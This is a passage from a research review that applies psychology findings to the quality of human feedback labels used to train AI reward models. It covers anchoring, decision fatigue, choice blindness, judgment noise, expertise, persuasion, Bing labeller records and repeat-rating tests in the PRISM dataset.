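The decline in approvals therefore looks real, but its cause remains uncertain. How cases were ordered is also disputed. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the prison service set the order at random, which matches neither the original account, in which it depended on when lawyers arrived, nor what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews. No one has randomly assigned prisoners to places in the queue and recorded the outcome. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Meier and colleagues mention a study in which voters were more likely to choose the status quo further down the ballot, but also one in which asylum judges were less likely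 to approve applicants seen earlier in the day.

The theory behind the original interpretation, ego depletion, has fared worse. It holds that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, people do something that requires restraint for a few minutes and then take an unrelated test. A 2010 analysis led by the psychologist Martin Hagger combined 198 such tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016 Hagger led a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, following a plan published in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, whose own experiments had supported the theory, then led another replication in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 participants and found an effect of 0.06.

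These replications remove the main theoretical reason for expecting a few difficult choices to exhaust someone. Their tasks lasted only minutes, though, so they don't show that a rater is as careful in the sixth hour as in the first. If decision fatigue exists and pushes people towards a default, raters with the same default would make the same errors. This could happen when raters approve or refuse an agent's actions, because that choice has an obvious default. When they choose between answers A and B, there is no obvious default, so tiredness might just add noise, unless tired raters share a shortcut such as picking the longer answer.

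### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participant then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

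A 55-point difference between the anchors produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, or about 0.36 points per point of anchor. If an AI grader's score influenced raters as strongly, a score 10 points too high would raise their average rating by about 3.6 points. The true effect could be larger, because a grader's score seems more relevant than a spin of a wheel, or smaller, because raters can read the answer itself.

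Anchoring has an unusually good replication record. In 2014 the Many Labs project tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. In its four anchoring questions, participants were given a limit that was far too low or far too high, then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. All four effects were large, and larger than in the original study. The anchors were true statements, though (Everest is more than 2,000 feet high), so participants may reasonably have taken them as hints.

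Expertise does not seem to protect people from anchoring. In *Sentencing Under Uncertainty* (2001), Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler gave German trial judges identical case materials and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The judges had more than 15 years of experience on average, and they read that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Those who saw the higher demand still gave sentences almost eight months longer, again about a third of the gap between the anchors, although few judges took part.

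Psychologists have three main explanations for anchoring:

- Insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, while the right answer is 40,320. People seemed to multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little. This account works best when people supply their own starting point.

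- Selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they think of facts that fit it, and those facts then influence their estimate. A rater who sees a score of 90 would notice the answer's strengths. This was long the leading account, but in 2019 Adam Harris and colleagues reported repeated failures to replicate one of its key results.

- Use of the scale. The anchor changes what the numbers mean to people and leaves their view of the object alone. After thinking about a small animal's weight, 1,000 pounds may sound like a great deal, so they assign a giraffe a lower figure without imagining a lighter giraffe.

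If an anchor only changes how raters use a scale, it will distort their scores out of 100 for AI answers but should have little effect on which of two answers they choose. If it changes what they notice, it will affect those choices too.

Judgments can also shift away from earlier items. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, gives the example of online workers deciding whether products match a search for "paella pan". An ordinary saucepan may look relevant after several products unrelated to kitchens, but not among real paella pans. The checklist classifies this as anchoring, but the effect runs in the opposite direction to that of the wheel of fortune, and many psychologists would call it a contrast effect.

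Whether raters share an anchoring error depends mostly on whether they see the same anchor. A grader's score that everybody sees, or a worked example in the instructions, will shift all their ratings in the same direction. The last answer a rater read is also an anchor, but its effects will largely cancel out across raters if each one sees the answers in a different random order.

### Preferences that change with the question

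Guesses about a number can be checked against its correct value, but it's less obvious that preferences are definite enough to get wrong. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

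Many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little when they name a price, but focus more on the odds when they choose. They found the same preference reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted.

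Putting options side by side can reverse a preference. In a study published in 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can recognise a torn cover without a comparison, but it's hard to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until one sees a dictionary with 20,000.

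A rater comparing two AI answers is like the people who saw both dictionaries, whereas a user normally sees just one answer. Side-by-side comparison may therefore lead raters to give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, such as the number of suggestions in an answer, and less to faults that would bother someone reading the answer by itself. Raters who use the same interface would largely share this error. Collecting both side-by-side and single-answer ratings for some of the answers would reveal it.

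Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this matters most for ambiguous or value-laden ratings, and much less when one answer is clearly better. They also point out that a constructed preference can still carry information. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, we can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. But if the choice depends on question wording or answer order, a model trained on it learns effects of the questionnaire's design.

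### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed their answers, with little overall trend. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, the pattern was close to what would result if a minority had firm opinions and everyone else tossed a coin. Converse called the coin-toss answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

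Some political scientists, beginning with Christopher Achen in 1975, objected that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. Clearer instructions would help with vague questions but wouldn't give people opinions they lack.

Non-attitudes are mostly noise, but they can still mislead a reward model. Suppose 20% of raters strongly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 80% have no preference and choose at random. A will win 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model will then score A about 0.4 higher than B, the same gap it would learn if every rater slightly preferred A. Collecting more labels will make the 60% estimate more precise, but it won't show that the gap comes from a minority with a strong preference.

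People with no real preference may still favor one option consistently. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist. A bias like this pushes people's choices in the same direction, and it has the most influence when the options are nearly equal. Randomly switching the positions of two answers turns the bias into random noise.

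### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they had made a choice, and in 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people can also be wrong about what they chose. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Each of the 120 participants did this with 15 pairs, but for three of the pairs the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph.

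Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. Those who noticed nothing readily explained their supposed choice, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

Participants may have had a real but slight preference that they soon forgot, so the experiment does not show that their original choices were arbitrary. People noticed swaps more often in later studies of moral and political attitudes, which Wu summarises, detecting between a third and a half of them as they happened. Wu has also found choice blindness in people comparing AI outputs. In all these cases, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the recorded choice is the one the person made, so asking raters to justify their labels is a weak check on the data.

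If a faulty interface reversed labels at random, the errors would weaken the reward model's preferences without favouring any kind of answer, whereas a fault that always recorded the left-hand answer would bias them. A reversed label may also affect the rater's later judgments. Wu cites follow-up work in which people who had accepted a swapped face were influenced by it in later choices, and in which reversed answers on political questions shifted how people intended to vote.

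## Psychology research on disagreement, expertise and persuasion

Two careful raters can label the same pair of answers differently even when neither is tired and the interface isn't misleading. The developer then has to work out whether either rater is wrong, whether an expert would do better, and how easily a persuasive answer could sway the raters.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the scatter in professional judgments into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher than another in general. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a judge is hard on robbers but easy on fraudsters. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Here is an invented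 example with two judges and two cases:

| | Bank robbery | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| Judge B | 6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Average | 8 years | 4 years | 6 years |

Each judge's average is one year from the overall average of 6, so level noise, measured as a standard deviation, is 1 year. If the judges differed only in general harshness, A would give 9 years for the robbery and 5 for the fraud, and B would give 7 and 3. All four real sentences are a year away from these figures, so pattern noise is also 1 year. The two combine as squares:

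$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

The total is therefore about 1.4 years. The judges agree about the fraud only because A's general harshness and A's leniency towards fraudsters cancel out. A might also have given the robber 9 years on another day. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper that applies the book to cancer treatment, counts this variation, called occasion noise, as part of pattern noise. Auditors who ask each judge only once cannot separate it from the rest.

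The book draws on a real audit from 1979, in which interviewers asked US federal judges to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 judges, who gave an average prison term of seven years. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in judges' general severity for 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly from judges responding differently to the same feature of a case, especially whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Pattern noise was therefore at least as large as level noise. The facts of the case explained only 4% of the variance in fines. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein put the average gap between two randomly chosen judges' prison terms at 3.5 years.

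In real cases, judges know more than seven facts about a defendant, which might make their sentences more similar. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared real sentences by judges with similar caseloads and found that two typical judges' average sentences differed by 4.9 months in 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, and by 3.9 months afterwards. These gaps are much smaller than 3.5 years, but they measure only level noise, so two judges with the same average could still disagree about most defendants.

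People who run organisations tend to underestimate noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10% of their average. The typical difference was 55%. For example, one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700.

The kinds of noise in human feedback depend on the question raters are asked. Scores out of 100 can contain level, pattern and occasion noise. Preference labels avoid the level noise that comes from scoring everything too high or too low, because a rater who scores every answer ten points too low will still pick the same answer from a pair. Asking for comparisons doesn't reduce pattern noise, and the same rater may still choose differently on another day.

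### When disagreement is not an error

Calling this scatter noise assumes that the judges were all trying to do the same thing. Clancy and colleagues also asked them what they wanted some of the sentences to achieve. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who had followed others in a raid that seriously injured a victim. In this case, 39% of judges mainly wanted to deter other people, 25% to rehabilitate the robber and 18% to deter the robber from offending again. The rest chose retribution or keeping the robber off the streets. A majority of judges shared a goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who disagree about the purpose of prison may each be giving the right sentence by their own standard.

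In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman replies that a court is meant to be consistent, so a sentence should depend on the crime and not on which judge a defendant gets. This reasoning applies to some rating tasks, such as deciding whether a drug dose is safe. It is much less convincing for judging the tone of career advice, because people can reasonably want different tones.

Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A developer might train models that adapt to different users if raters have different values, but should rewrite the question if they read a word differently.

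A developer could ask raters the same question twice to find out whether a split comes from firm disagreement or from inconsistent answers. Suppose raters split 60–40 in favor of A over which of two answers, A or B, is more helpful, and they see the same pair two weeks later. If every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A each time, about 52% would give the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²). If every rater had a firm view, nearly all of them would repeat their answer. Some may remember their first answer, so it helps to hide the repeated pair among many others.

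Ghafouri and colleagues warn that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass this test, so a stable answer doesn't rule out a disagreement about the word. The developer could then ask separately which answer is more informative, more comforting and easier to act on. If raters agree on all three, they see the same qualities in the answers, and either understand "helpful" differently or weigh those qualities differently. Giving everyone a single definition should remove a disagreement about the word. If raters still split when asked which answer they would rather receive, they probably want different things.

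Some stable disagreements are mistakes. A rater who believes a medical myth will give the same wrong label every time. Repeating or rewording the question won't reveal the error, so someone who knows the medicine has to check the label.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee good judgment, because experience doesn't always produce skill. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successful intuitions of people such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his documenting professionals' errors. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but largely agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with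 quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both reliable cues and feedback on their judgments. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but they have few reliable cues to learn, since any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it.

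People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself.

James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on professions found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. For instance, an auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical, and that neither professionals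 nor observers can easily see where a person's skill ends. Confidence is little help, because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

When cues are weak, even a simple formula often does better than a professional. A 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons of the two, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63, professionals were more accurate in 8, and neither was clearly better in 65.

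A formula built from a person's own judgments can be more accurate than the person. In a study using 861 patients' profiles, Lewis Goldberg (1970) had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each of the 11 scores and used those weights to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They applied the same weights every time, but contained no medical knowledge that the clinicians lacked.

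Psychologists explain this with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A judge can't see the truth directly and has to infer it from cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply this idea to chatbots, where a reader infers qualities such as informativeness from an answer's length, formatting and other features. One linear formula predicts the truth from the cues, and another predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, $r_a$, is the correlation between ratings and truth:

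$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge uses them. $G$, or matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights. $C$ captures anything the judge knows that the formulas leave out, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another. Replacing the judge with their own formula removes inconsistency, making $R_s$ equal to 1, but it also removes the term containing $C$, which leaves an accuracy of $G R_e$.

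Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 sets of judgments in 78 papers, almost 320,000 judgments in all. Matching averaged 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, while the formulas that imitated them would have reached 0.64. Matching averaged 0.71 when people had more than three cues to consider and 0.88 when they had fewer.

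Expertise does not seem to change this result much. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies of realistic decisions in which judges received no feedback. Formulas were again more accurate than the judges on average, and there was no clear evidence that their advantage depended on the field or the judge's expertise. There were exceptions. Clinicians and students both beat their own formulas when they estimated people's IQ from inkblot test results.

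In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) conclude from this research that inconsistency usually limits human judgment more than bias does. But the method favours that conclusion because it measures accuracy as a correlation. A correlation doesn't change if a judge adds ten points to every score, so it can't detect one large class of bias.

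A reward model resembles Goldberg's formulas but is far more complex. It applies what it has learned consistently, so it could be more accurate than the individual raters whose judgments it was trained on. But if raters give too much weight to a confident tone, the reward model will too, and more consistently than they did.

### A rater who never learns the outcome

A rater comparing two answers about treating back pain may have reliable cues to learn, since some treatments work and others don't. But the rater marks one answer as better and never finds out whether a patient who followed it recovered. This fails Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition, an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. Ten thousand such labels should therefore make the rater faster and perhaps more confident, but there is no reason to expect them to improve the rater's judgment of back pain.

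This is easier to fix in some rating tasks than in others. After choosing between two versions of a program, a programmer can run the code and learn within seconds which one works. It might take years to learn whether advice about changing careers was good, and even then one person's success would be weak evidence.

A developer could instead tell raters how often they agree with one another. That would teach them to predict their colleagues' ratings, which is useful if the colleagues are right. But if most raters miss the same kind of error, a rater who notices it will seem unreliable and may learn to stop reporting it. The physician with unwashed hands also received feedback that confirmed a mistake.

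Experts can bring skill to labeling from jobs that give them feedback. A physician who has treated back pain for years may spot a harmful recommendation at once, but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a frightened patient will understand the answer. Paying a physician to judge both would make sense only if the physician had some way of learning whether each kind of judgment was right.

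Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed learning experiments and found that the most effective feedback was telling people how the cues relate to the truth, rather than whether each judgment had been right. Showing raters how often detailed-looking citations turn out to be false might therefore teach them more than a daily accuracy score. The experiments mostly used short lists of numerical cues, so this would need testing with long answers.

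### How people weigh advice

When raters can't judge an answer for themselves, they have to decide how far to trust it. Psychologists study a simple version of this problem by asking people to estimate a quantity, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. If a person first dates a historical event to 1800, sees an adviser's estimate of 1850 and changes the answer to 1815, they have given the advice a weight of 30%.

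People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion, even when they have no reason to think they know more. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Phoebe Bailey and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39%. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

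People can give advice less weight than their own estimate and still lose little accuracy. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 29%, and giving the advice a steady weight of 39% cuts it by 28%. But this benefit depends on combining the two estimates each time. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that people often keep their own estimate or adopt the other person's outright instead. Someone who keeps their own answer 61% of the time and copies the adviser's the other 39%, without being able to tell which is better, also gives advice an average weight of 39% but gains no accuracy.

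These experiments study people who have already formed an opinion. A rater who sees an AI grader's score first may instead anchor on it, so asking raters for their own score before showing them the AI's could reduce its influence from excessive to modest.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers had more influence, regardless of their accuracy, when people could not see how accurate advisers had been or had to pay to find out. When people could see advisers' past accuracy, those who were confident but wrong lost credibility. People were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record. A rater who never learns whether an answer was right is in much the same position as the people who lacked this information, and may also be swayed by confidence.

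### Surface cues and arguments

People can judge a message by its arguments or by surface cues such as its length or the reputation of its source. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) studied this by playing students a speech in favour of a compulsory final exam. Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years. The speech contained strong or weak arguments and supposedly came from either an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

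In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments students read for a proposed exam. Students with nothing at stake were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take the exam found nine weak arguments less convincing than three. Raters seldom have to live with the advice they choose, so they might behave like the students with nothing at stake and favour longer answers. Pay or professional pride might make them more careful.

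The evidence for this theory is more mixed than the original experiments suggest. The theory also predicts that people who enjoy thinking hard will respond more to the quality of arguments, but Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found no such effect in 2016. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then found the effect with a revised procedure, which suggests that the result depends on details such as message length and the choice of arguments.

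### How easily people are fooled

Psychologists disagree about how gullible people are. Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone (1993) argued in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and need effort to reject it afterwards. Their participants read crime reports in which red text marked false statements, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to search for digits while they read. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false details made the crime seem worse and about 6 years when they made it seem milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years.

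The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes the opposite view. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe, keep track of who has been reliable and evaluate the reasons they are given. He thinks people reject good information more often than they accept bad information, and cites, among other evidence, the low weight they give to advice. He also cites a later test of Gilbert's theory, in which Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) found that distraction did not make people believe false statements when knowing that a statement was false gave them useful information.

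Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits and phone calls, in US general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. This may not hold for a rater reading about an unfamiliar chemical reaction, because voters already know the parties and hear from both sides, and the rater has neither advantage.

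Mercier's strongest evidence for AI oversight is about how people respond to arguments. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved a difficult logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. To test whether groups just follow their most confident member, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier (2014) gave individuals written arguments with no signs of confidence. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone did the reverse. Debate as an oversight method relies on judges responding to arguments in this way. However, these puzzles have solutions that are easy to verify once someone explains them, and many questions about an AI system's behaviour do not have such answers.

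People are poor at telling who is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who correctly accepted 61% of true statements but recognised only 47% of lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%. A judge who knows that one of two debaters is wrong can't believe both, which removes some of this bias towards trust but does little to help the judge tell them apart. Under the signal detection model used for vigilance, the same rates imply that a judge choosing between one honest and one dishonest speaker would be right about 56% of the time. Participants in these studies usually had no facts to check and no opponent to point out a lie, so a debate has to provide both for judges to do much better.

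## Records from labelling operations and preference datasets

Companies and research teams that collect labels usually record who gave each one and when. Researchers can use these records to check whether the errors found in psychology experiments also occur in paid labelling, and how large they are. The records are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are, because nobody controlled the conditions.

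### Bing's search labellers

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined labels Microsoft had collected while running its search engine, Bing. A labeller saw a search query and a web page, and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

The labellers had good reason to be careful. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so rushing earned them nothing extra. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors continued to check their work. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more incentive to hurry.

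Labellers working between 2 and 6 a.m. gave much lower scores than average, while those working in the morning and early afternoon gave higher ones. The gap between the lowest and highest hours was about 6.5 points. It remained after the analysis accounted for differences between individuals, so it was not just a result of harsher people working at night. Scores also varied over the week, and the pattern differed by country. American labellers gave higher scores at weekends, and Spanish labellers gave very low scores on Mondays.

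These effects matter because the differences Bing wants to detect are small:

| Comparison | Difference in score (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Two versions of the search engine | At most a few points, usually |
| Hour of the day, compared with the average | −3.8 to +2.7 |
| Day of the week, compared with the average | −1.0 to +1.2 |
| Each further hour in a session | +1.1 |
| Each further page from the same website | +0.5 |
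| A fairly harsh and a fairly generous labeller (first and third quartiles) | 13 to 15 |

If people scored the old version of the engine at 4 a.m. and the new one at noon, the new one could appear several points better even if the two were identical. This could easily happen by accident, since a team may label its existing system first and the experimental one hours or days later. Mixing both versions' pages in one queue largely solves the problem, because tired labellers then score pages from both. Differences between harsh and generous labellers are larger than any of the other effects, but they are also fairly harmless if everyone scores pages from both versions.

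In April 2021, one of Bing's daily measures, which normally moved by about 0.1 points, fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The measure combined tens of thousands of labels. Even if each label had 20 points of noise, the average of 20,000 labels would typically vary by only 0.14 points. Independent mistakes could therefore hardly have caused the fall, so many labellers must have shifted in the same direction.

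Most of the drop in scores came from a few countries, and a major religious festival had just begun. Scores returned to normal after the festival. Fasting, late nights or changed routines might explain the drop. Thomas and colleagues found no change in the labelling system or workload, and a fresh set of labels did not reproduce the drop. But they never interviewed the labellers, and they acknowledge that the festival is only a plausible guess.

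### Changes over a working session

Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour within a session, meaning a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. Successive scores also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

Thomas and colleagues think that tired people stopped checking thoroughly and assumed that a page was adequate. This fits the laboratory finding that people detect fewer problems the longer they keep watch. Practice could explain the faster work but not the higher scores. An interface that made the buttons for good scores easier to click might explain both. At night, though, scores fell the longer people worked, and fatigue alone doesn't obviously explain why the drift reversed.

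*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in a much smaller set of records, from three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three people, and long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between labellers fell most steeply.

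Longer runs of the same label may mean that annotators had stopped thinking about each text, but a change in the texts could also lengthen runs. With three equally common labels in random order, runs would average 1.5 labels. If one label became correct 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the average would rise to about 1.8, even if annotators were just as attentive.

### First labels, familiar sites and the left-hand side

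In Bing labelling sessions that began with a "perfect" label, later "perfect" labels were 46.78% more common than usual, a relative increase that would raise a 10% share to about 15%. After a first "bad", later "bad" labels were 9% more common and "perfect" ones 14% less common. Every label was more common than usual in sessions that began with it, except "fair", which people seldom used.

Microsoft showed pages in random order, so starting with an excellent page did not make a labeller more likely to see others next. Some of the match between first and later labels may come from generous labellers, who would use "perfect" throughout. However, a lasting habit can't explain why the second label matched the first more often than the third did, with the match continuing to weaken until the first label's influence disappeared some time after the tenth. That decline looks like anchoring on the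 labeller's own first judgment.

Thomas and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with search labels, in which the documents people saw first could raise or lower their later ratings. In one, people who had seen twenty poor documents rated the next ones higher than people who had seen twenty good ones did. In another, seeing a perfect document first made people more likely to call the second one perfect. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect of earlier documents by subtracting a fixed amount.

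Familiarity with a website also raised scores. Labellers scored a page about 2 points higher the fifth time they saw one from the same website than the first time. If raters similarly come to prefer a familiar writing style, they might favour the model whose answers they read most often.

Bing also asked people to compare two pages of search results side by side. In one test, 1,000 untrained people compared a normal page with an otherwise identical one on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, and 21% did when it was on the right. Experienced labellers were much less biased. Across more than 50,000 choices, being on the left increased a page's share by about 2%. The shoppers who judged identical stockings favoured the right, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the setting.

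In the largest set of records, which covered over 300 million small tasks done by more than 100,000 people, workers' agreement with known answers fell by 0.3% for each additional type of task they worked on in a day. Thomas and colleagues do not claim that switching between types of task caused the errors. People may switch because they are already doing badly, or because they have been barred from a task for poor work.

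### From web pages to AI answers

Some of these findings should apply to preference labels better than others. Changes in how generously raters score over the day need not matter, since they affect both answers in a pair. Left-side bias affects comparisons directly. Careless reading could too, since a rater who stops checking facts may start to prefer whichever answer has less noticeable mistakes.

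The pace of work also differs. A labeller may get through ten web pages quickly, but ten pairs of long legal answers could take a whole morning. If a first judgment influences the next ten, it would affect much more of the day's work on the slower task. But long answers also give people more to think about, which might reduce boredom and weaken the anchor. The Bing records can't show which effect is stronger, though time-stamped records from people rating AI answers could.

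Since late 2022, Bing has used language models together with expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements, according to *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023). Its staff found the models more accurate than any third-party labeller, and much faster and cheaper.

### Four kinds of response in PRISM

Even a well-rested rater may give a label that does not reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such labels in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI models' replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four kinds and proposed a treatment for each:

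| Kind of response | Example of one rater's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
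| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But a rater might score a greeting lower after seeing a livelier one from another model. The 44 cases also include only people who changed their scores, so they don't measure what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

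Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them, reversing the order of the two answers, and checking whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items about the same value. The cheapest test is to repeat about 5% of items, with at least 20 others between each item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which presents a dataset about how AI models use their memory of a user, reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, people would be this consistent if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). When the original preference was slight, only 17 of 29 choices stayed the same. The researchers then tested their models on only the stronger preferences, which gave them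 cleaner labels but left out the closest comparisons.

### Wording effects in PluriHarms

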